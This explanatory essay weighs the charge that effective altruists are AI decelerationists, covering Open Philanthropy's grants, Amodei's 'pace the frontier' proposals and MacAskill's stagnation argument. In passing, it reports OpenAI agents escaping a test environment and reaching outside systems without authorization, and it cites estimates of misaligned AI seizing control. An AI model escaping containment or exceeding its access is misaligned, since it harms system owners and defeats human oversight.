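# Effective altruists' pro-growth record and the charge of AI decelerationism

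## Who calls effective altruists AI decelerationists, and on what evidence

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that began in several places in the late 2000s, whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways to help others that do the most good. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in Oxford, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. In the United States, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell to work out which charities achieve the most per dollar, while Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over whether a superintelligent AI would drive humanity extinct. The magazine editor Clara Collier gives this history in Collier and Crawford's *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, and adds that the groups have cooperated ever since without fully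 merging.

The movement's largest funder is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, it has granted more than $4 billion since 2014, including over $1 billion in 2025. It has funded work on malaria, housing reform, scientific research and existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The work on existential risk from AI has made the movement enemies.

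Critics' favorite word for effective altruists is "decel", short for decelerationist, meaning someone who wants slower technological progress, especially in AI. The insult spread with effective accelerationism (e/acc), a loose online movement that appeared in 2022, took its name in mockery of EA, and wants technology and AI to advance as fast as possible. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the best-known statement of a similar outlook, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and claimed that a campaign against technology had been running under various names for sixty years. His list of those names starts with "existential risk" and includes "de-growth". He thus treated people who worry about one technology and people who want the economy to shrink as the same kind of opponent, and "decel" can still mean either.

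### The accusers' case

The critics' argument is roughly that a handful of very rich donors who believe AI may kill everyone pay for the institutes that study the danger, the groups that publicize it and some of the people who advise Congress about it. They add that two of these donors, Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic, an AI company that argues for regulation. In the critics' view, Americans have come to fear a technology that the Chinese welcome, and the United States will lose the AI race if Washington acts on that fear.

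Parts of this are well documented. Politico's 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. An Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board, and Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president. But the critics in that article had almost the opposite complaint. They feared that talk of extinction would lead to licensing rules that protect the leading AI companies.

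David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI and crypto czar, gave the charge its current form in November 2025, when he blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. His evidence on funding came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She attributes more than $1 billion of spending on AI's existential risk to a small group: Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX. She identifies Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest donor and calls the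 result a top-down movement with no grassroots.

In September 2026 government officials took up the accusation. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning about AI in a thread that drew 173 million views, according to Johnston (2026) in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for slower progress soon afterward. The Department of War then posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called its ideology "dangerous". These remarks add no evidence for the charge. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, interpret them as an attempt to discredit anxiety about AI before it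 leads to legislation.

The *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, did try to supply evidence. In its October 29 issue, *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" by Silicon Valley's effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Wang's story starts on July 21, when OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped their test environment and gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Two days later, two congressmen, both recipients of Anthropic donations, introduced AI bills. On July 28, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", with organizational help from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Wang traces Guidelight's leaders and Encode's donors to effective altruism, and claims that the EA network exploited the letter, the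 incident and Coxon's resignation.

### Three charges under one word

These accusers are making at least three claims, and no single body of evidence could establish them all.

One version of the charge is that effective altruists oppose technology in general. To support it, critics would need to show that effective altruists have resisted progress across many fields, including energy, medicine and construction as well as computing. Extensive funding of faster progress outside AI would be strong evidence against it.

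A much narrower claim is that many effective altruists want frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, to advance more slowly. The evidence is their own proposals, so a reader only has to check what they propose and whether the people proposing it are effective altruists.

The claim of a hidden campaign to manufacture public fear needs the most evidence. Establishing it requires plans, payments or instructions that the organizers concealed, and some reason to think either that they do not believe their own warnings or that the public would have stayed calm without those warnings. Shared donors and old friendships are not enough, because nearly every political cause has both.

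### What the calls for a slowdown ask for

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" is milder than its reputation. Its signers ask Washington to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", that is, of AI systems building their successors. The letter had 1,134 signers at launch according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,293 two days later according to Notebookcheck, and 1,324 in early August according to the programmer Simon Willison. Mowshowitz, who would have gone further himself, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers want mechanisms ready for later use and do not call for a change of pace now.

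Amodei does call for one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
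- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also thought the proposals for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones.

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. For the speed limit, the most concrete of these, Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next, while Anthropic will wait 14 days for now, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its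 next model by at least six weeks.

In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later he qualified this a little. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he wrote on December 6 that the American industry should not pause on its own. He thought a global pause was worth attempting and could give safety researchers an extra year or two, but he put the chances of China joining at "very low".

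Others want much more. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate hard with China. The Center for AI Safety reported that the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit the development of superintelligence had drawn over 50,000 signatures. Roytburg notes that some groups close to EA favor pauses, while Open Philanthropy has leaned toward funding technical research.

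The narrow charge is therefore true of many effective altruists, who are open about it. Still, the letter and Amodei's essays are weaker evidence for it than both sides assume. Many effective altruists work at the leading labs, but a lab employee's signature does not show that the signer is one, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both endorsed Amodei's September call. By the end of 2026, wanting slower frontier AI no longer reliably identified someone as an effective altruist.

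Abi Olvera, a former diplomat who has been around the movement since 2017, argues in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that the "doomers", who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity above 50%, are a loud minority. She says most of the AI safety people she knows work on issues like chips, cybersecurity and export controls. She may well be right, though her evidence is mainly her own acquaintance. But her argument doesn't fully answer the charge, because a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% can still have good reasons to want a slower pace. Amodei, for example, wants a slower pace even though he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

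### Is there a hidden campaign?

Sacks's polling shows that Americans like AI less than the Chinese do, but it doesn't show why. Blaming "propaganda money" ignores every other difference between the two countries. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a prominent newsletter on EA, told Fortune that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers that the billionaires talk about. That answer was better in November 2025 than it is now. Nolan and Forlini cite a later Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But by then the public had reasons to worry that no donor needed to invent. People had heard about the Hugging Face break-in and a lab researcher's resignation, and had seen heads of AI companies ask for a slowdown.

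Weiss-Blatt's map of hundreds of separate university labs, nonprofits and blogs shows that the money is concentrated. Adelstein objects that a shared donor and a shared vocabulary do not amount to coordination, and he calls the reality "more fragmented and less sinister". He seems right about coordination, but concentration matters even without a plan, because a field with one dominant funder will tend to study what that funder finds interesting.

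Larger sums have also been reported, but the largest is implausible as a measure of spending on AI. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, reported that a donor network centered on Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion, and the *New York Post* presented this as spending by "doomers." Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the figure along with a smaller one, $611 million for candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organizations, which is about a tenth of the total. Coefficient Giving's grants for all causes since 2014, including malaria nets, come to something over $4 billion. Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement, found just over $1 billion for AI's existential risk. It is far more likely that the $5.9 billion includes a great deal of giving unrelated to AI than that she missed several billion dollars.

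Wang's links are specific enough to test. Page Hedley of Guidelight was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but Hedley held the post from 2024 to 2025, after FTX collapsed in 2022. Steven Adler, also of Guidelight, once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute. Wang calls its founder, Jason Crawford, a "fellow effective altruist", but in his exchange with Collier, Crawford describes himself as "neither a utilitarian nor an altruist". He is a leading figure in progress studies, a movement that studies the causes of progress and argues for more of it, and he opposes licenses for training runs, so a former job at his institute is a strange thing to cite as a tie to a slowdown network. The letter's organizers announced the help they received from the two nonprofits, which is how Wang knows about it.

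The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a better case about Coxon in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argues that the press portrayed Coxon as a programmer who was suddenly alarmed, when he had worried about AI for years, had belonged to the network before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic, and had picked his moment with its help. If so, the public got a misleading story. But Goertzel also finds Coxon's fear "heartfelt", and it is ordinary politics for sincere people to time their announcements well.

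The evidence most awkward for the movement concerns discreet influence on officials and manufactured fear. Spokespeople told Politico that neither Open Philanthropy nor Horizon screened fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But in a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it expected no particular worldview. A researcher at RAND, a think tank with Open Philanthropy grants, circulated a plan for AI licensing and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet; RAND explained that the plan was not yet final. The nearest thing to an admission of manufactured fear comes from Olvera. After many conversations, she believes that more of the doomers see a real but smaller chance of disaster and "convey certainty to spur action" than truly hold the high estimates. She disapproves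 of this, and her account supports a charge of exaggeration against one wing, though she offers it as an impression.

Tyler Johnston makes the same accusation against the accusers. He collected over 10,000 tweets, sorted them into nine lines of attack on AI safety advocates, and found that each line spiked right after Coxon's resignation, with heavy posting from accounts tied to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and industry political groups. Pixel Envy cites a Wired report that marketers for one such group, Build American AI, offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video. These offers are real evidence of a campaign. The tweets have the same weakness as Wang's timeline, because people reacting to the same event will post at the same time even if no one has organized them.

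### Opposition to technology as such

The accusers offer very little evidence for the broadest charge. The spending that Sacks cites from Weiss-Blatt concerns only AI. Open Philanthropy told Fortune in response to Sacks that technology and scientific progress "have drastically improved human well-being", and that much of its work focuses on them for that reason. Any funder in its position would say so, and only its grants can confirm the statement. Collier says that effective altruists' worries are mostly confined to AI models and gene synthesis, and that many of them are "temporarily embarrassed techno-optimists" at heart. Crawford does not dispute their intentions, but warns that they may become "neo-Luddites" in effect if they neglect how their proposals fare in actual politics.

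## What Open Philanthropy has funded: housing, innovation and science alongside AI safety

Open Philanthropy began funding work on economic growth in 2015, starting with housing. Many academics already thought that zoning rules were pushing up rents, but hardly anyone was organizing to change them. Alexander Berger, who then handled the funder's US policy work and is now its chief executive, made small grants to groups in California and to the first conference of the YIMBY ("Yes In My Backyard") movement, which campaigns to loosen land-use rules that limit new housing. He recalls in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that these grants were enough to make Open Philanthropy the young movement's biggest funder.

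By March 2025 the housing grants totaled almost $27 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025). Since 2021 Open Philanthropy had also given over $20 million to work on innovation policy, the rules and institutions that speed up or hold back new technology. It was a founding donor of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a bipartisan think tank in Washington that worked with the National Science Foundation in 2023 to test new ways of funding risky research. It also backed the Institute for Replication, which checks whether published scientific results hold up.

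The Abundance and Growth Fund took over both programs in March 2025, with a plan to spend at least $120 million over three years. Good Ventures committed $60 million, and the rest came from other private donors, including Patrick Collison, the Stripe co-founder who helped launch progress studies. At $40 million a year, the fund would spend almost as much in one year as the two older programs had spent in ten. It can also fund work on energy permitting, clinical trials and noncompete clauses.

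The economist Matt Clancy runs the fund. Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the New Leader of Our Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025) discloses that when he got the job he was also a senior fellow at IFP, one of the fund's grantees. Such overlap seems to be normal wherever one donor dominates a small field, though critics find it sinister in AI safety.

One of the fund's early grants, in April 2025, was $100,000 for the annual conference of Jason Crawford's Roots of Progress Institute, according to Longterm Wiki's *Roots of Progress Institute — Annual Conference*. So Wang was right that Crawford's institute is tied to effective altruists' money, but the money was for promoting progress. Longterm Wiki also lists $1.1 million over two years for Convergent Research, which launches large scientific teams that each pursue one technical goal and share the results.

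Open Philanthropy also funds science directly, mostly on diseases of the poor. *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, a 2025 essay by Berger and Oehlsen, lists late-stage trials of the R21 malaria vaccine and the tuberculosis vaccine MTBVAC. It also lists research on gene drives in mosquitoes, which are genetic changes that spread themselves through a wild population. A donor with a general dislike of technology would be unlikely to fund this research.

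In 2025 the funder added a Global Growth Fund for poorer countries and hired Justin Sandefur from the Center for Global Development to lead it. Berger wrote that he was excited to be "(finally) doing more to accelerate economic growth". The "finally" is fair, since about $47 million in a decade is not much for a funder of this size.

### From a grant to a home

The growth argument for housing grants is that local rules keep developers from building densely in a few rich cities, so people who could earn more there can't afford to move. If the rules loosen, developers build more, housing gets cheaper than it would have been, and more people work where they are most productive. Open Philanthropy also expected "returns to agglomeration", the gains from many workers and companies clustering in one place. Philanthropists can help because current residents vote against new buildings and the people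 who would live in them can't vote there yet.

Open Philanthropy was an early supporter of Open New York, a grassroots group that organizes for more housing. In December 2024 the city council passed "City of Yes", a zoning reform that Open New York had campaigned for. The reform reduces or removes requirements to build parking, allows small second homes on existing lots, and makes it easier to turn offices into apartments. New York's Department of City Planning expects it to add 80,000 homes over 15 years. Coefficient Giving describes it as the city's largest zoning overhaul in more than 60 years but concedes that New York needs hundreds of thousands more homes.

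Open Philanthropy cannot take credit for 80,000 homes. That number is a forecast by the department that drew up the reform. The mayor also wanted the reform, and Open New York was not the only group pushing for it.

Armlovich (2026), in *Housing reforms we want to help fund*, explains how the Abundance and Growth Fund, where he works, evaluates housing grants. The fund estimates how many additional homes a grant will produce, after allowing for what would have happened anyway and for the contributions of other advocates and funders. It can justify paying about $470 for each such home in six expensive metropolitan areas, including New York, so a $1 million grant has to account for roughly 2,100 homes. The price is so low because the fund wants about $1,000 of benefit for every dollar it spends, which is what it thinks the same dollar could achieve in global health and poverty relief. This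 implies that an additional home in one of these areas is worth about $470,000 to society.

If Open Philanthropy deserved all the credit for 80,000 homes, this model would justify $37.6 million in grants, more than the funder had spent on housing everywhere. With 5% of the credit, it would justify about $1.9 million. Even a small share could make a grant to a local advocacy group worthwhile. But the share is a judgment call by Open Philanthropy's own staff, and the organization has an interest in claiming credit.

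In his 2026 letter, Berger writes that grantees "led the charge" on City of Yes and on SB 79, a California housing law, and that such wins will enable hundreds of thousands of homes. A year earlier, the funder had claimed only that Open New York "helped" pass City of Yes, which seems safer. Berger is more modest about the R21 vaccine. Katharine Collins, one of his program officers, co-invented it as a graduate student, and he writes that she deserves much more of the credit than the funder's later money does.

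### Why ideas are worth subsidizing

Any number of people can use an idea at the same time. Once someone has worked out how to treat infections with penicillin, every hospital can do it, and the discoverer collects only a small share of the benefit. Companies therefore do less research than would be best for everyone. The gap is widest for early-stage work with distant profits and for medicines for poor people. Governments also underinvest, because much of the benefit goes to other countries. Berger and Oehlsen acknowledge that markets sometimes work. Drug companies, for example, invested heavily in the new weight-loss drugs because they expected to profit from them.

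The economists Ben Jones and Larry Summers estimate that each dollar of research and development returns $14.40 to society. In rough terms, they suppose that a country spends a share s of its output on research every year, which makes output grow at a rate g. One year's research then leaves output higher by a fraction g in every later year. If future benefits lose value at a rate r per year, that permanent gain is worth g/r of a year's output today. Dividing by the cost, s, gives a return of (g/r)/s. With growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5% and research spending of 2.5% of output, this comes to 0.36/0.025, or 14.4.

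The formula's obvious weakness is that it assumes research causes all growth. Coefficient Giving's announcement, which cites Jones and Summers, also cites the Stanford economist Chad Jones, who attributes about half of the past half-century's growth in US income per person to ideas. Putting half the growth rate into the formula lowers the return to about $7, which is still excellent. The formula also gives an average over all research, and the next dollar may return less. But Clancy and his colleague Tom Davidson found returns above $14 when they counted the benefits to other countries.

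All of these figures are far below the fund's bar of 1,000, though the bar is in different units because the fund gives more weight to gains for poorer people. The gap helps to explain why so much of the growth money goes to think tanks and advocates. If a small group persuades a government to spend its research budget a little better, it can affect far more money than it costs. The $14 estimate doesn't show whether the group does persuade anyone.

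### The AI safety money

Coefficient Giving reports that it gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, in more than 200 grants, for technical AI safety, which is research on making AI systems reliable and controllable. The 2025 total is about four times what the growth fund planned at launch to spend per year. A single grant to one safety group, Redwood Research, was $36 million (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*), nearly as much as the growth fund's planned annual budget.

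It is therefore wrong to present Coefficient Giving as mainly a growth funder. But the four-to-one ratio is rough, because it compares AI grants already made with planned growth spending. The AI figure also leaves out grants for AI policy, and the growth figure leaves out vaccine trials and the Global Growth Fund.

Technical safety research is not a campaign to slow AI down. A researcher who finds a good way to catch deceptive behavior in a model may help a company release that model sooner. To show that the funder is decelerationist, critics would have to add up its grants to groups that advocate delay, and the $157 million is a poor estimate of that total.

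Global health receives far more money than either program. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would give $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 through 2028, including $2 billion for expanded work on malaria. Smith puts the funder's giving at $7 billion so far, well above Longterm Wiki's count, and expects it to give $2 billion in 2026. If Smith is right, the $5.9 billion that the *New York Post* attributed to "doomers" would be most of Coefficient Giving's total giving so far, which includes money for malaria nets.

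### The argument for funding both

Berger and Emily Oehlsen, now Coefficient Giving's president, think that philanthropists should look for valuable things that markets and governments neglect. New ideas qualify, and so does protection against a global catastrophe, because everyone benefits from it and no company can charge them all. Making AI more capable mostly doesn't qualify, because companies already have very strong commercial reasons to do it, and competition gives them an incentive to cut corners on safety. So although Berger and Oehlsen think the median outcome from AI is likely to be very good, they spend the bulk of their AI money on guarding against the worst outcomes.

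This is a decent explanation of why Open Philanthropy rarely funds faster AI development. It doesn't fund weight-loss drugs either, and people don't take that as a sign that it opposes them.

Berger and Oehlsen go further and argue that safety is itself a kind of progress, a point they borrow from Crawford, who wrote that "a safer technology is a better technology". Much of the recent progress in self-driving cars, for example, is progress in safety. Safety can also speed up the adoption of a technology. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a public backlash helped to stop the approval of new American reactors for more than 30 years, although plants already under construction still opened.

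Crawford's claim holds "all else being equal", which limits its use as a reply to people who complain about decels. They have in mind the cases where safety causes delays. Berger and Oehlsen admit that there are many such cases. They think safety rules have held back nuclear power too much, ethics boards delay low-risk research for months, and environmental reviews now block clean energy.

Berger and Oehlsen describe nuclear power as one of the safest forms of energy. An accelerationist could use their nuclear example against them, replying that public fear did more damage than the accident and that donors who pay for warnings about AI are preparing a similar backlash. To answer this, Berger and Oehlsen have to show that advanced AI is much more dangerous than a nuclear power station. They may be right that it is, but general arguments about progress and safety don't establish it.

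Critics of the pro-growth defense can correctly object that housing grants are not evidence of a funder's view of AI. Someone could want more apartments in Brooklyn and also a ten-year ban on new AI models. Housing grants aren't even good evidence of a funder's view of technology in general, since apartment buildings aren't a new technology. They do make it implausible that the funder wants the economy to shrink. The vaccine trials, the gene drives and the metascience grants (for work on how to fund and conduct science better) are much better evidence about technology, even though the funder reserves about a fifth of the metascience money for work that should help biosecurity. None of these grants counts against the narrow charge, which concerns only frontier AI.

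Coefficient Giving's record may not represent the whole movement's. Berger told Smith that the EA label has "a lot of baggage" and that many of his staff come from outside the movement, though he still shares its goal and pays for much of its infrastructure. Most of the money comes from one couple, so their grants are good evidence of what the movement's biggest donors want but weaker evidence of what its members think.

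### Grants that bear on AI progress

A few grants fall under both headings. Open Philanthropy supports work on vaccines and on threats such as syphilis by David Baker, a Nobel laureate whose laboratory uses AI to design proteins. Baker's methods can also produce proteins that neutralize snake venom, a use of AI that the market neglects because many of the people who would benefit have little money.

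Through the Abundance and Growth Fund, Coefficient Giving supports research and advocacy on high-skill immigration, so that the United States and other productive democracies can get the best AI talent in the world. More AI researchers in America should make American AI advance faster. Cheaper housing around San Francisco, where many of the leading labs are, would have the same effect on a smaller scale. A funder would not support either cause if it wanted above all to slow American AI, but it might well support both if it wanted democracies to stay ahead and also to be careful.

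Two think tanks that Open Philanthropy supports take similar positions on AI policy. IFP has urged the federal government to create special zones with fast permitting for AI data centers, and it favors limits on exporting advanced chips to China. The Foundation for American Innovation, which is on the political right, has also supported both faster energy permitting and export controls. Sacks says Open Philanthropy's money will make the United States lose the AI race, but some of that money went to groups that are trying to help the country win it.

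The most awkward grant for both critics and defenders of Open Philanthropy is the $30 million over three years that it gave OpenAI in 2017, when Karnofsky also took a seat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no significant products, so the argument that AI companies have plenty of commercial money did not yet apply. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to influence how OpenAI approached safety and governance, but the grant was for general support and helped to pay for the lab that later released ChatGPT.

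### Too close to the AI companies?

Some critics think effective altruists do too little to hold AI back. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists are too closely tied to AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future. Williams wants humanists to lead instead.

Two moves to Anthropic show this closeness. Karnofsky joined the company in January 2025. Joe Carlsmith had led the Open Philanthropy team that examined the beliefs behind its priorities, with a special focus on AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

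The financial ties may soon matter more than the personal ones. Nan Ransohoff of Stripe estimated that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, and Smith calls Coefficient Giving "a favorite of Anthropic executives". Anthropic went public in November 2026. Berger says "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and he told Smith that you don't necessarily want AI companies "regulating themselves". Redwood, which his organization helped to start, was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyze the Hugging Face break-in. Still, whatever its staff believe, a funder that hopes for gifts of Anthropic stock has a financial reason not to want frontier AI stopped, and that is a problem even if nobody has acted in bad faith.

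Williams and Sacks can't both be entirely right, because if effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies to stop them, they are unlikely to make America lose the AI race. A critic could try to reconcile the two complaints by claiming that the movement wants to slow every company except Anthropic. Anthropic's decision to delay its own next model is only weak evidence against that, since the delay may be as short as six weeks.

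## MacAskill on stagnation and Karnofsky on the most important century

Two of effective altruism's founders, William MacAskill and Holden Karnofsky, have opposite worries about technological progress. MacAskill devotes a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to the danger that progress will stop. Karnofsky argued in 2021, in the "Most Important Century" essays on his blog Cold Takes, that progress may soon become faster than anyone can follow. Both are longtermists, meaning they think improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.

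### How progress could run out

MacAskill starts from the claim that people make the easy discoveries first, so each advance leaves harder ones to make. Einstein transformed physics in 1905 while working as a patent clerk, whereas the Large Hadron Collider took 25 years, thousands of people and about $5 billion. In the *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill cites an estimate that American research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, and he puts the fall since 1800 at a factor of 500 or more.

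MacAskill bases his main estimate on the United States after 1950, where research effort grew by about 4% a year and income per person by about 2%. If research effort has to grow twice as fast as technology, then doubling the level of technology takes 2², or four, times as much research. A narrower measure of technology gives a factor of eight, so he chose the number more favorable to growth.

A country can keep this up for a while by turning more of its people into researchers. The United States spends about 3% of its output on research and development. Spending 100% would give it about 33 times as much research, which under the fourfold rule is enough for two and a half doublings of technology, or about 90 years of growth at 2%. After that, research could grow only as fast as the population.

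But the population will probably shrink. MacAskill relies on a projection in *The Lancet* that world population will peak soon after mid-century and fall substantially by 2100. He compares it with a United Nations forecast in which growth slows but does not stop by 2100. He writes that if the world relied on Switzerland for all its new technology today, it would progress very slowly, and that in a future with fewer people and harder problems, "the entire world will be in the position of Switzerland."

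The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, quotes that passage and objects that MacAskill treats a growth model as a forecast. Chad Jones, the economist whose models MacAskill uses, warned that his results on falling population "are not a forecast" and that AI could keep growth going. Schliesser also asks why MacAskill gives so little attention to educating the rest of the world to the Swiss standard. This is a good question, but better schools may only postpone the problem. MacAskill counts about 3.6 billion people in countries rich enough to contribute much to research. Including everyone else would roughly double that number, which by the fourfold rule would delay stagnation by about 20 years. The real gain could be larger, since many people in the richer countries aren't educated to the Swiss standard either.

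MacAskill takes AI seriously as a way to avoid stagnation, because software that could do research would make up for the missing people. But in 2022 he wasn't confident that it would arrive in time. He gave a 35% chance that growth this century would slow toward stagnation, 30% that it would speed up (perhaps because of AI), 25% that it would continue at about the usual rate, and 10% that a catastrophe would kill billions. He added that he would probably disagree with several of his numbers by the time the book came out.

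### Why stagnation would be dangerous

MacAskill mostly doesn't complain about the wealth that a stagnant world would miss, and the blogger Scott Alexander explains why in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. The economy can't grow forever in a universe with a limited number of atoms. If people will eventually reach some ceiling and stay near it for millions of years, getting there a thousand years late makes little difference to total wealth over that time.

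Ordinary pro-growth policy looks even less important on this timescale. MacAskill thinks that reforms such as better scientific institutions could at most raise the growth rate for a limited period. His example is a rise from 1.5% to 2% for a century, and he says even that would be enormously difficult to achieve. It would make people about 60% richer than otherwise. That would be a huge benefit to them and their children, but it matters far less than whether civilization survives.

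Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* recounts MacAskill's comparison of civilization to a climber on a sheer cliff. If the climber stops, he eventually tires and falls, but if he keeps going he can reach the safety of the summit. Humanity already has nuclear weapons and is learning to engineer deadly pathogens, with no reliable defense against either. The longer people stay at this level of technology, the more chances they have to destroy themselves. MacAskill therefore calls stagnation "one of the biggest sources of risk of extinction or permanent civilizational collapse".

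If the chance of such a catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through 1,000 years without one is about 37% (0.999^1,000). MacAskill notes that this risk would be purely additive, because when growth restarted, people would still have to survive the dangerous inventions they had postponed.

Stagnation could also change people's values. As Alexander explains the argument, people in a growing economy are more willing to make sacrifices for the future, while people in a stagnant one protect what they have and fight over the rest. If growth restarted, the culture at that time might have very different values from today's, and it could shape the long-run future.

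MacAskill points out that if stagnation has a 90% chance of lasting a couple of centuries and a 10% chance of lasting 10,000 years, its expected length is over 1,000 years (0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180). But this average is a misleading guide to the danger, because humanity can only go extinct once. If the risk of extinction were 0.1% a year, a stagnation certain to last 1,180 years would end in extinction about 69% of the time, compared with about 26% for MacAskill's mix of short and long stagnations.

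A yearly risk of 0.1% is also much higher than MacAskill's own estimate. He puts the chance that civilization ends this century, leaving aside a takeover by AI, at between 0.1% and 1%. Even at 1% a century, civilization would have about a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 years of stagnation. The risk could be higher if bioweapons became easy to make and defenses never caught up, but the cliff metaphor gives no reason to expect this.

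### How likely is it?

Eli Lifland, the forecaster who now wants an immediate pause in AI research, reviewed the book in 2022 and thought MacAskill had ranked his priorities in the wrong order. He put the chance of stagnation this century at 5%, compared with MacAskill's 35%. Five forecasters from his group, including Lifland, also gave a combined estimate of 5%, with individual estimates from 1% to 10%.

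Most of the disagreement is about AI. Lifland gave an 80% chance that AI would transform the economy by 2100 if no catastrophe came first, while MacAskill's numbers imply about a third. Lifland's estimate leaves at most a 20% chance of stagnation. They also disagree about how likely stagnation is without such AI. MacAskill's figures make it slightly more likely than not, while Lifland says 25%, partly because he expects some countries to try human cloning or genetic enhancement before they accept permanent decline.

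The gap is just as wide on the danger from AI. MacAskill gave a 3% chance that AI systems with the wrong goals would take control of civilization this century, and Lifland gave 35%. He got there by multiplying six guesses, from an 80% chance that people will be able to build sufficiently capable AI agents to a 95% chance that losing power to them would be a catastrophe:

0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.35

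One reader found it suspicious that six guesses about such different questions all fell between 75% and 95%. Lifland agreed it was a little suspicious, and said that with more thought he could end up anywhere between 10% and 90%. His 35% is better read as "a lot more than 3%" than as a precise estimate.

Given their estimates, MacAskill could reasonably be torn about speeding up AI to escape stagnation, but for Lifland it would be a terrible trade. At the high end of MacAskill's range, a 1% risk per century, his mix of short and long stagnations implies that about 8% of stagnations would be fatal. Multiplying that by his 35% chance of stagnation gives a risk of almost 3%, about the same as his risk from AI takeover. With Lifland's 5% chance of stagnation, the risk from stagnation is only 0.4%, compared with 35% from AI.

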